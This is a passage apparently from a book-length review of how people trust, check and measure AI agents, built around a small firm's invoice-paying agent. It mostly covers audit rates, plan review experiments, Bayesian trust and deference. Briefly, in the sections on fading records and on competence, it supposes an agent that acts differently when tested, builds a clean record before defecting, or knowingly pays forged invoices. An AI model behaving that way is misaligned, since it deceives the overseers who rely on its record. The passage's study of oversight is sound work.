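The supervisor can make explaining worthwhile for the robot by deciding how often to watch without regard to trust. With the costs above, the unexplained short route costs 6 + 17w if the supervisor watches with probability w, which exceeds 12 once w is above 0.35. Suppose an explanation adds 5, bringing the cost of the short route to 11. At the highest level of trust, where people watch only 23 per cent of the time, the robot does better by keeping quiet, at a cost of about 10. If the supervisor instead watches a random 36 per cent of tasks, however much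 people trust the robot, explaining has the lowest cost, and the robot no longer has a reason to build trust because trust does not reduce supervision. The owner could also check a fixed share of her invoice agent's payments at random, at least among those where the agent chose the steps.

### Reading the plan before it runs

Many language-model agents now show a plan and wait for approval before they act. In principle this solves the owner's problem, because she can judge one route instead of having to imagine 15,625. But people may not be able to tell a bad plan from a good one.

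He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people an assistant built on GPT-3.5 and six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a flight. Three of the assistant's six plans had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action as the assistant carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither. All of them said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

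Across the four groups, only 3 to 27 per cent of participants judged the plans for the three flawed tasks correctly, whereas 75 to 97 per cent did so for the sound ones, because people trusted nearly every plan. Averaged over tasks, participants who could not edit the plans distrusted about 13 per cent of the flawed ones and about 13 per cent of the sound ones. Their approval therefore did not indicate whether a plan was sound. If one plan in ten is bad before such a review, one in ten of the approved plans is bad as well.

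The scoring was a little harsh. He and colleagues counted it as a mistake to trust the credit-card plan, which they had graded as imperfect, yet the assistant completed that task correctly in 78 per cent of fully automatic runs. Trusting the currency plan was more clearly a mistake. It put two transactions into one step, but the software could perform only one action per step, so the plan never worked unless someone edited it. Although a tutorial had explained this rule, at most 20 per cent of the people who saw the plan but couldn't edit it distrusted it.

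Letting people edit the plans did not improve their judgement and slightly lowered the quality of the plans on average. Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent, but people also changed plans that needed no correction. On a simple alarm-setting task, success fell from 95 to 75 per cent among participants who could edit the plan but not the actions. Editing also raised mental demand and lowered people's confidence in the plan.

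Stepping in during execution helped more in at least one case. When the assistant planned a trip to Japan, its plan was sound, but it usually selected an itinerary that did not fit the request. Letting participants correct its actions raised the success rate from 6 to 23 per cent. Across tasks, about a third of those with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result, so even a perfect reviewer of plans would have missed those failures. GPT-3.5 is long out of date and current agents carry out plans far more reliably, but a newer model's bad plans are probably no easier to recognise, since they are likely to be just as well written.

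Professionals who work with agents every day have similar trouble. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skip or give up on the reasoning an agent displays because it takes too much time and attention. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a developer who released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said, but admitted to being no judge of the language. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and became more confident when they agreed, which is reasonable only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. *Waypoint* (2026), on planning with coding agents, cites evidence that reviewers approve more of the agents' code changes over time and comment on fewer of them. The cause could be better agents or tired reviewers.

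Judging single actions is also hard. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40 and 67 per cent of the overreaching actions that a permission prompt showed them, depending on the permission system. Showing people more does not necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's past steps on 12 employees of a technology firm. The employees found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A test this small could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy, but it is a bad sign that the employees became more confident without becoming more accurate.

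Giving reviewers a specific task has produced better results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans for writing tasks and the drafts based on those plans. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. Another named the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

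Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a designer who asked users which review screen they preferred would have chosen the less effective one. The experiment used only writing tasks, and every draft followed its plan. It is unclear how well looking for assumptions would work on a plan with forty steps, or for someone doing it for the hundredth time.

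It does suit the invoice agent. The owner would probably approve a tidy plan such as "update Harlow's bank details, then pay". If she has to state the first step's assumptions, she may notice that it relies on the new account number being genuine, and she can telephone Harlow on the number she already has. But her approval covers only the plan she read. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent executes, so the payment software should also refuse any account or amount that was not in the approved plan.

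## Uncertainty: how much evidence trust needs

Once the owner has phoned Harlow Paper and confirmed the new account number, she no longer has to trust the agent about it. She needs trust only when she is uncertain. Yet people usually say that they trust others in order to live with less uncertainty, so trust seems both to require uncertainty and to reduce it.

The puzzle goes away if the two uncertainties are about different things. When the owner hands over the invoices, she becomes more certain that her suppliers will be paid this month but less certain how the agent pays them. She could watch every step, but that would take the hours the agent was supposed to save. Trusting the agent replaces one uncertainty with another, which is worthwhile if the new one does less harm. That depends on her evidence about the agent and on the kind of uncertainty that remains.

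### Known odds, unknown odds and unlisted outcomes

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, borrow a distinction between risk, ambiguity and uncertainty from decision theory. Under risk, a person knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in roulette. Under ambiguity, the person knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, though more information would reveal them. Benk and Sokol reserve "uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can list every possible outcome. They call these situations large worlds, and those in which every outcome can be listed small worlds.

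If the firm had used one unchanging agent on the same kind of invoice for ten years, the chance of a wrong payment would be close to a known risk. A new agent's error rate is ambiguous. The owner's list did not include the trick of creating an order to make the match succeed until somebody thought of it.

People tend to dislike ambiguity. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that psychologists have since offered to many people. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. An owner who feels the same about agents will prefer a mediocre agent she knows to a new one that may be better.

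### From a record to a degree of trust

A record of past payments reduces ambiguity. *A Metacognitive Approach to Trust and a Case Study* (Muntean, 2019) describes the usual Bayesian picture, in which the trustor starts with some degree of belief in the agent and revises it as she sees what the agent does. Suppose the owner starts with a uniform prior, treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the probability of a rate p is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ, and the probability she assigns to the next payment succeeding is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

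Take two agents that have both succeeded 95 per cent of the time:

| | 19 correct out of 20 | 950 correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rate for the next payment | 0.909 | 0.949 |
| Chance that the true rate is above 0.909 | 58% | over 99.99% |
| Chance that the true rate is above 0.9875 | 3% | practically none |
| Expected gain from an unchecked payment | $0 | $17.60 |
| Expected gain from a checked payment | $31.40 | $33.00 |

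For the short record, the chance that the true rate is below x is 21x²⁰ − 20x²¹. This is 42 per cent at the break-even rate of 0.909, so there is a 58 per cent chance that the true rate is above break-even. The expected gain from unchecked delegation is still zero, because the true rate can exceed break-even by at most 0.091 but can fall much further below it. For a decision about the next payment, the owner should use the expected rate and ignore the 58 per cent.

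The long record makes it almost certain that the agent beats break-even but falls short of 0.9875, so the owner should keep checking the agent for as long as it stays the same. The short record leaves a small chance that the agent is good enough to use without checking.

This openness can be worth money. Suppose nobody could check payments, and the owner had to choose between an agent known to succeed ten times in eleven and the one that had succeeded 19 times out of 20. Neither has any expected gain on the next payment. But if she could first find out the second agent's true success rate, and drop the agent if the rate was too low, she would gain about 10 dollars per payment on average. She gives up that potential gain if she avoids the agent because its odds are unknown.

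The owner can stop checking when the agent's expected rate of correct payments reaches 0.9875, which takes 78 correct payments with no mistakes. If the agent makes one mistake, she needs 158 payments in total. To be 95 per cent sure that the true rate is above the threshold, she needs 238 correct payments in a row. She can gather this evidence only by checking, since a wrong payment that nobody notices looks like a success. If her staff catch four errors in five, an agent with a true rate of 0.95 will appear to have a rate of 0.96.

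The prior matters most when the record is short. An owner might have heard that such agents succeed 97 per cent of the time, and give this as much weight as 100 payments of her own. She would then expect a rate of 0.967 after 19 correct payments out of 20, compared with 0.909 under the uniform prior. After 950 out of 1,000, the two priors give 0.952 and 0.949.

### Subjective logic

An expected rate does not show how much evidence is behind it. The computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed subjective logic to keep track of both, and set it out in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001). An opinion in this logic has three parts that add up to 1:

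belief = s/(s + f + 2)  disbelief = f/(s + f + 2)  uncertainty = 2/(s + f + 2)

| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 19 correct out of 20 | 0.864 | 0.045 | 0.091 |
| 10 correct out of 20 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.091 |
| 950 correct out of 1,000 | 0.948 | 0.050 | 0.002 |

To get a probability, the owner picks a base rate, the rate she would assume without any evidence. She multiplies the uncertainty by it and adds the result to the belief. With a base rate of 0.5, 19 out of 20 gives 0.909, the same as under the uniform prior. A base rate of 0.97 gives 0.952.

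The logic also has rules for second-hand opinions. Suppose a neighbouring firm reports the record of 19 out of 20, and the owner's opinion of that firm's reports is 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty. Under Jøsang's discounting rule, she multiplies the firm's belief and disbelief by 0.8 and assigns the rest to uncertainty. Her opinion of the agent is then 0.691 belief, 0.036 disbelief and 0.273 uncertainty. Doubting the neighbour lowers both her belief and her disbelief in the agent, which seems right. She can also pool reports from several firms by adding up their counts, but this counts the same evidence twice if two of the firms watched the same demonstration.

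"Uncertainty" in this logic means a shortage of evidence, regardless of whether the evidence is relevant. After twenty payments to regular suppliers, the uncertainty is still 0.091 when the next invoice comes from a stranger.

### What a record assumes

Estimating trust by counting successful payments assumes that the agent stays the same, that the tasks are similar, and that results are independent once the success rate is known. A vendor's update may change the agent without changing its name, and results are not independent if failures come in batches on days when the order file is slow.

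One common fix is to give old results less weight. Suppose each result loses 2 per cent of its weight with every later payment. The whole record, however long, can then never count for more than 50 payments. Even an agent that never fails stays below an expected success rate of 51/52, or 0.981, so it never reaches the 0.9875 at which the owner could stop checking. If frequent updates lead her to discount old results this way, she has to keep checking even if every update improves the agent.

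Fading helps with agents that drift, but less with agents that reason about their situation. In *Abram Demski*, a profile for the research training programme MATS, the AI safety researcher points out that intelligent agents can break otherwise robust patterns, and often do so deliberately. The coaxing trustees in the trust game built up excellent records before they kept the money. An agent that behaves differently when tested could do the same, so the owner's count should include some payments that the agent had no reason to think anyone would check.

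### When to let a better-informed agent decide

An agent's record shows how often it succeeds. The owner may also wonder whether to let the agent decide something it knows more about than they do, such as whether an invoice is genuine. Philosophers discuss this as deference. The simplest rule, called Reflection, is to adopt the expert's opinion whenever you learn it.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why Reflection fails for modest experts, who are unsure whether their own opinions are the ones to defer to. Its numbers can be applied to an invoice that the owner thinks is equally likely to be genuine or forged. The expert here is whatever opinion the agent's files support. If the invoice is genuine, they support 90 per cent confidence that it is genuine, and if it is forged, 80 per cent confidence that it is forged. This expert is modest because 90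 per cent confidence that the invoice is genuine leaves a 10 per cent chance that it is forged, and so a 10 per cent chance that the files really support the other opinion. If the owner learned that the expert opinion was 90 per cent, she could work out that the invoice must be genuine. She would then be certain instead of 90 per cent confident, which breaks Reflection even though this expert is plainly worth following.

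New Reflection, a popular fix, tells the owner to adopt the opinion that the expert would have after learning that it was the expert. This rule is too weak. If the expert instead assigns a probability of only 20 per cent to whichever possibility is true, the owner can still satisfy New Reflection, even though this expert would lose every even bet on the matter.

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to let it make any decision on your behalf, using its probabilities and your preferences. They call this condition Value. They then prove that it is equivalent to a condition on opinions, which they call total trust:

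E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

E(X) is the expert's estimate of X, whatever that turns out to be, and E_π is the estimate of the person deferring. In words, if the person deferring learned that the expert's estimate of X was at least t, their own estimate of X would also be at least t.

Suppose that paying the invoice gains 40 dollars if it is genuine and loses 100 if it is forged, and that holding it back gains nothing. The expert's estimate of the value of paying is 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 100 = 26 dollars if the invoice is genuine, and −72 dollars if it is forged. If the owner learned that the estimate was at least 26, she would know the invoice was genuine and her own estimate would be 40, so total trust holds at that point, as it does everywhere else in the example. On her own she would hold the invoice back, because paying has an expected value of −30 dollars.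 The expert pays only if the invoice is genuine, which is worth 20 dollars on average. Total trust guarantees only that the owner expects the expert's choice to be at least as good as her own. If a forged invoice costs 400 dollars, for example, the two choices are equally good, because the expert holds the invoice back in both cases, as the owner would.

Half of the proof is short. Suppose total trust fails for some quantity X, so that the owner's estimate of X, given that the expert's is at least t, is below t. Suppose also that the expert can choose between X and a fixed sum that lies between the owner's estimate and t. The expert takes X in exactly the cases where the owner would rather have the fixed sum, so she prefers to take the fixed sum herself. The other half takes more work and shows that any decision the owner would rather make herself yields a quantity for which total trust fails.

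The condition has to cover quantities as well as yes-or-no questions. Dorst and colleagues describe a person who trusts an expert on every yes-or-no question about three possibilities. A bet gains 29, loses 3 or loses 13, depending on which possibility is real. Whichever it is, the expert expects to gain (6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, respectively) and so takes the bet. The person, whose probabilities for the three are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, expects the bet to lose 0.26. Trusting an agent's answers to factual questions is therefore a weaker form of trust than trusting it with money.

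Most experts are worth following only on some questions. Dorst and colleagues point out that, for a limited set of questions, handing over decisions and adopting the expert's opinions come apart even if the expert is not modest. Suppose the agent states its confidence that each invoice is correct:

| Stated confidence | Share of invoices | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 99% |
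| 92% | 30% | 88% |
| 30% | 20% | 30% |

The owner does better by letting the agent decide than by deciding without it, and better still by using its reported confidence to decide for herself. If she had to treat all invoices alike, without checks, she would pay none, since only 82 per cent are correct. If the agent decides, it pays the invoices in the first two rows, and she gains about 14 dollars per invoice received. If she reads its confidence and allows for its overconfidence at 92 per cent, she pays only those in the first row and gains 17.80 dollars.

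All of this concerns competence. In the theory, the expert supplies the beliefs and the owner supplies the preferences, as if the expert had no interests of its own. But an agent could know exactly which invoices were forged, and so have opinions worthy of total trust, and still choose to pay them.

### Trusting a successor

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust relative to a list of possible modifications: a trustor trusts a trustee if it would not prefer to make any of them, given the opportunity. When the owner has the payment software refuse unapproved accounts, she changes what the agent can do. By this definition, she does not trust the agent on that point, even if she speaks well of it.

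The trustor and trustee can also be the same agent at different times. Demski and colleagues say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it. They want to know when an AI system that can rewrite itself would keep its safeguards.

An agent can distrust its later self just because that self will reason from new information. In the counterfactual mugging puzzle, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent 100 dollars, provided that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 dollars. After heads, paying only loses money, so an agent that reasons from what it now knows will refuse. Before the toss, that agent would want to rewrite its later self to pay. An agent that follows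 updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this conflict by doing whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

In one version of this theory, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. Demski and colleagues easily prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks, because for every plan that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. They find the result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and has no later decisions to trust. Demski (2024) remarks in *Seeking Collaborators* that trust is easy if you can anticipate everything the other party will do, but that this is unrealistic. The owner also has to trust an agent whose steps she can't foresee.

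Another version chooses one action at a time, and this can go wrong. Suppose an agent has to choose twice between pressing a red button and a green one, and forgets its first press before making the second. It earns 10 dollars for two greens, 5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it thinks its other press has less than a one-third chance of being green, it presses red and may earn 5 dollars instead of 10. It would then have a reason to modify itself.

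Demski and colleagues prove that this kind of agent also has no strict preference for self-modification, provided that five assumptions hold. The agent has to know that its later choices will follow the same rule, but not what they will be. These assumptions are restrictive, however. A modification can change only one later choice, and the agent must value that choice at least as highly as it would if it could already identify the best option. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They present the theorems as sketches. An agent that is content with its successor passes on its aims whether they are good or bad, so self-trust alone gives the owner no reason to trust it.

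MATS's newer *Abram Demski* describes a shift towards the human side of the problem. The model now has two reasoners with limited computing power, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress, and the question is when one should trust the other. Each is a logical inductor, meaning roughly that it improves its beliefs over time so that no easily computed betting strategy can exploit it without limit. Demski has begun extending the total-trust results to this setting, but the work has yet to produce practical advice.

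### When the agent states its confidence

The owner's work would be easier if the agent told her how sure it was. Muntean makes this a condition of trust, along with the ability to correct one's own models, and assumes that an agent is more likely to be right when it is more confident. That assumption does not hold for every agent. An agent that put "91 per cent" on every invoice and was right 91 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its figures would not help her decide which invoices to check.

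An agent's stated confidence is useful when it separates the cases the agent is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. If its confidence were high for regular suppliers and low for new ones, as its accuracy was in the earlier example, the owner could check only the new suppliers' invoices. She would gain about 90 cents more per invoice than by checking them all. The gain is small because her checks are cheap, and it would be larger if each check took an expert an hour.

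In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) examined whether people use information about a model's uncertainty well. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Four of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers, while the others also saw the model's uncertainty in one of three forms: a bar for the whole answer, a map with a figure for each supporting or opposing argument, or red shading on individual words. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept each answer.

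| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Each argument | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Clicked a link | 56% | no significant change | 32% | no significant change |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Final answer correct | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading individual words increased agreement with the model by about six percentage points both when the model was right (from 83 to 89 per cent) and when it was wrong (from 52 to 57), so the shading did not help people tell when the model was right. The map of arguments reduced link-clicking and web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that a clear display let people judge reliability without outside sources, but the people who saw the map were not significantly more accurate.

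The experiment cannot isolate the effect of showing uncertainty in more detail, because the three displays also differed in other ways. The map showed arguments for and against the answer, but the bar did not, and the uncertainty figures came from different methods. The model, GPT-4o mini, was also old, and the researchers did not select answers for the quality of its uncertainty figures, so participants may have had little to learn from them.

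The even mix of right and wrong answers also affects the conclusion. If the model had been right nine times in ten and people had agreed at the same rates, those who saw no uncertainty would have been correct about 79 per cent of the time and those who saw shaded words about 84 per cent. Accepting every answer would have made them correct 90 per cent of the time. People would probably agree more often with a better model, but whether a display that encourages agreement looks harmless, useful or dangerous depends on how often the model errs.

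Wording matters as well as detail. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the model expressed doubt in the first person, while impersonal phrases such as "it is not clear" had weaker effects. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Changing the wording to match the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. An agent that has reliable information about its own uncertainty can thus mislead people by leaving it out.

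*As Confidence Aligns* (2025), by Jingshu Li and colleagues, reports that people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI displayed, and that this effect could persist after the AI was no longer involved. Telling people straight away whether their decisions were correct reduced the effect. At the firm, an overconfident agent might therefore make the person checking it overconfident too.

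People may also require more evidence from an AI from the start. An abstract in Amsterdam Trust Summit's *ATS 2025* (2025) reports two laboratory experiments on clinical advice, analysed with models from the same family as the drift-diffusion model. Participants set a higher threshold for accepting advice from an algorithm than from a human. Strong enough evidence will still meet a high threshold, so it is different from a bias against AI. Whether the threshold is too high depends on how good the two advisers are and how serious a mistake would be.

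### Whether calibration is the right aim

Every calculation so far has relied on a list of outcomes and a way to tell a correct payment from a wrong one. Benk and Sokol argue that many decisions have neither, and that researchers have applied trust calibration far beyond the industrial settings it came from. In their example, a hiker in fog asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and is injured. The hiker's trust matched the tool's accuracy about distance, but that didn't prevent the injury.

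They argue against calibration as a general aim for three reasons. First, calibration requires a fact that settles whether the advice was correct, and there may be no way to establish one for a question such as which path will avoid an injury. Second, it requires a stable standard, but advice can change what a person wants while they are still deciding. Third, it requires a fixed set of options, but asking only whether to trust the tool leaves out alternatives that might have been better for the hiker, such as waiting, turning back or asking someone with more experience.

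Benk and Sokol distinguish between working out the goals and options, choosing how to decide, and making the choice itself. Delegating to an AI is one way to decide. Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit list others, including adopting a rule in advance and proceeding in small steps. Benk and Sokol want AI tools to help people frame a decision as well as make the final choice.

The hiker example does not quite prove their point. The hiker relied on a distance-measuring tool for safety advice. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, the tool was trustworthy to a different contract from the one the hiker needed. Specifying the task more carefully would have exposed the mistake without any new theory of large worlds. The argument is stronger where nobody could have specified the task beforehand, as when a patient discovers during treatment what matters most to them.

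Decision theorists would answer that researchers need to define the problem better. Benk and Sokol describe Ziyang Guo and colleagues' measure of reliance as one that assumes known utilities and compares people with a rational decision-maker. Jessica Hullman and colleagues, in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2025), argue that researchers who leave the decision problem vague cannot show that participants decided badly. Unless someone has defined a good decision, it is unclear what it means to say that participants trusted too much. Benk and Sokol reply that this standard excludes the situations that interest them most.

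Both sides have a point, but about different tasks. The decision theorists are right that anyone who claims in an experiment that people trust AI too much needs a standard for "too much". Someone who has to act in a large world may have no such standard and still need to decide. Benk and Sokol concede that it is hard to judge the process when the outcome is bad, and they offer no test for a good process. They argue against a general-purpose use of calibration, but not against its narrower use.

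Most of the invoice agent's work takes place in a small world, where the owner can count errors and compare costs. She can't work out the probability of tricks she hasn't imagined, but she can limit the damage they do. She might start the agent on small invoices and have the bank hold every first payment to a new account for two days so that she can reverse it.

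## Measuring how far people trust an agent

After the agent has paid small invoices for a few months, a researcher could measure the owner's trust in it by asking her, by counting how often she checks its payments, or by taking her pulse while it pays a large bill. These measures may give different results. She might rate her trust at six out of seven but check every payment because checking takes little effort, and her pulse might race because the bill is large.

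### Questionnaires

A questionnaire records the attitude people report. The best-known one for trust in machines comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (2000). Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues collected words that people connect with trust and distrust, had other people rate how similar the words were, and used the ratings to group them into clusters. They turned the clusters into 12 statements, each rated from 1 to 7. Some statements express trust ("The system is reliable") and others distrust ("I am wary of the system"). Researchers often reverse the distrust scores and average all 12.

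An average score can hide differences in why people distrust an agent. Everett and colleagues point out that the same scale includes "The system has integrity". If one bookkeeper gives the invoice agent 7 for reliability and 3 for integrity, and another gives it 3 for reliability and 7 for integrity, both average 5 on these two items. But the first worries that the agent will do something underhand, while the second worries that it will make mistakes.

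Multidimensional scales report such qualities separately. The one by Malle and Daniel Ullman gives separate scores for performance trust and moral trust, and lets people answer that a quality does not fit the machine. Separate scores are useful because the importance of each quality depends on the system. Everett and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 AI systems in which performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust in Google Maps, while morality was the stronger indicator for autonomous killer drones. However, a twenty-item scale is too long for people to fill in after every payment.

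A single question, such as "Do you trust ChatGPT?", is quick enough to repeat, and Chen and colleagues asked one after every move of their table-clearing robot. However, chance affects a single answer a good deal. If half of the variation in answers to one question reflects real differences between people, averaging the answers to four equally good questions raises that share to 4 × 0.5/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 80 per cent. The researcher also cannot tell from a single question what the person meant by "trust".

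Most scales mix questions about the respondent's trust with questions about the system, such as whether it is reliable. Everett and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate the two cleanly, because one ordinary meaning of trusting a system is expecting it to perform well. But if trust is an expectation held at one's own risk, a good opinion of the system is only part of trust, and most scales contain far fewer questions about the risk.

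### Choices and bodily signals

Behavioural measures usually record how much people rely on an agent. In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994), John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and switch between manual and automatic control as they liked. People tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than their own skill, so switching reflects the difference between these two attitudes.

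Suppose a bookkeeper thinks the invoice agent spots 90 per cent of forgeries and that she spots 95 per cent. Her colleague thinks the agent spots 70 per cent and that he spots 60 per cent. She trusts the agent more than he does, but she is the one who overrules it when they disagree with its verdict.

Workload has a similar effect. A bookkeeper with 300 invoices to clear by evening will accept more of the agent's verdicts than one with 30, even if they think equally well of it. Someone whose employer has removed the old software has to rely on the agent whatever they think of it. People may also rely on a machine to avoid responsibility. Everett and colleagues cite a die-rolling experiment in which people were more likely to cheat when they could delegate the reporting to an opaque algorithm. Those people presumably expected the algorithm to misreport in their favour, so a researcher would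 be wrong to treat their delegations as evidence of confidence in its honesty.

The trust game measures trust by how much money someone sends, but that amount also depends on how they feel about losing it. In the earlier 20-dollar game, consider two investors who are both 80 per cent sure that the trustee is fair. An investor who cares only about the average payoff sends all 20 dollars. A cautious investor, who values money by its logarithm and treats the 20 dollars as everything she has, sends 60p − 40 dollars, where p is her probability that the trustee is fair, so she sends only 8 dollars.

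When the trustee is an AI, players may also wonder what the money means to it. Everett and colleagues warn that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do, so the game may not work well with them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used survey items alongside the game, so they did not rely on either measure alone.

Researchers can record physiological signals continuously without interrupting anyone. In *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines Using EEG and GSR* (2018), Kumar Akash and colleagues used brain activity and skin conductance to predict whether people would say they trusted a simulated car's obstacle sensor, and were right roughly 70 per cent of the time. They trained the model on people's own answers, though, so its predictions cannot be better evidence of trust than those answers.

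Other signals more obviously have causes besides trust. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) notes that heart rate reflects stress but not necessarily trust. Drivers who look at the road less often may trust the car, or they may be bored.

### Judging twice

Following advice shows little if the person would have reached the same answer alone. Researchers therefore often have people judge a case, show them the advice, and let them judge it again. With numerical answers, they can compute the weight of advice:

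weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a bookkeeper expects a bill of 1,000 dollars, the agent says 1,400 and she settles on 1,100, she has given the agent's estimate a weight of 0.25. Whether that is too low depends on how accurate each of them is. If her estimates are typically off by 200 dollars and the agent's by 100, and their errors are independent and average zero, the best weight is 200²/(200² + 100²), or 0.8, so even an equal weighting would give the agent too little weight.

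The design has drawbacks. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the first answer, and when the two are close, small changes in the final answer alter it greatly. People may change their answer just because they looked twice, which a control group without advice would reveal. Stating a first answer may also commit them to it or make them think harder. One experiment on predicting re-arrest compared people who judged first with people who saw the AI's advice straight away, and found no clear difference in accuracy. But few people at work write down their own answer before looking at the machine's, so the design may measure reliance under better conditions than usual.

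### Separating two kinds of loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) build on this design in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They object to the common definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests people rely on it too little. Yet in some of these experiments most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which by the common definition means people rely on it too much.

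Their alternative compares people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and must choose between the person's first answer and the AI's. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the final decision follows the AI. Cases where the person and the AI agree don't count, because following one also means following the other.

Suppose a bookkeeper and the invoice agent disagree about whether each of 100 invoices is genuine. The agent is right on 90 per cent of the 60 typed invoices and 20 per cent of the 40 handwritten ones. Each verdict is either yes or no, so the bookkeeper is right whenever the agent is wrong.

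| | Typed: follows agent | Handwritten: follows agent | Reliance level | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the agent | 60 | 40 | 100% | 62 |
| Best possible | 60 | 0 | 60% | 86 |
| Best possible at 70% reliance | 60 | 10 | 70% | 80 |
| First bookkeeper | 50 | 20 | 70% | 66 |
| Second bookkeeper | 40 | 20 | 60% | 58 |

Always following the agent beats never following it, which would give 38 correct answers, so 62 is the baseline. Combining the two judgements well could add up to 24. The losses are shares of that 24:

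- Reliance loss comes from following the agent too often or too seldom. For the first bookkeeper it is (86 − 80)/24, or 25 per cent.
- Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. For her it is (80 − 66)/24, or 58 per cent.

The second bookkeeper follows the agent exactly as often as a rational person would, so he has no reliance loss. He still does worse than if he had always followed it, because he can't tell its good advice from its bad. Telling him about the handwriting would solve this problem, while telling him to change how much he trusts the agent would not.

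The example also shows a flaw in the common definition, which counts unavoidable errors as failures of reliance. Even the best possible bookkeeper accepts 6 wrong verdicts and rejects 8 right ones, and nobody with the same information could have avoided those 14 errors.

Guo and colleagues applied their measure to three published experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The researchers had suspected that explanations didn't help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it too much, but this caused little of their loss in performance, which came mostly from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI much more accurate than they were. A rational person would have gained almost nothing from using their own judgement as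 well, so the experiment was a poor test of teamwork. Stating the AI's accuracy and showing a heatmap of influential words led to similar reliance losses, but discrimination loss was smaller when people saw the accuracy.

The benchmark is a practical weakness. Real cases differ in many ways, and each may appear only once in the data. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the data as a complete description of the world, which in effect lets the rational person know which adviser was right every time. This makes the benchmark too demanding and can exaggerate how badly people discriminate. They report that a coarser version, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions. Every version measures decisions, so a bookkeeper who trusts the agent would get the same score as one who follows it under orders.

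### When people agree but miss the error

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured scrutiny, agreement and reported trust separately. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a short text describing a situation, and read an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some participants read unaltered reasoning, while others read reasoning that the researchers had changed by leaving out an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how far they agreed with the verdict, and finally whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

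| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
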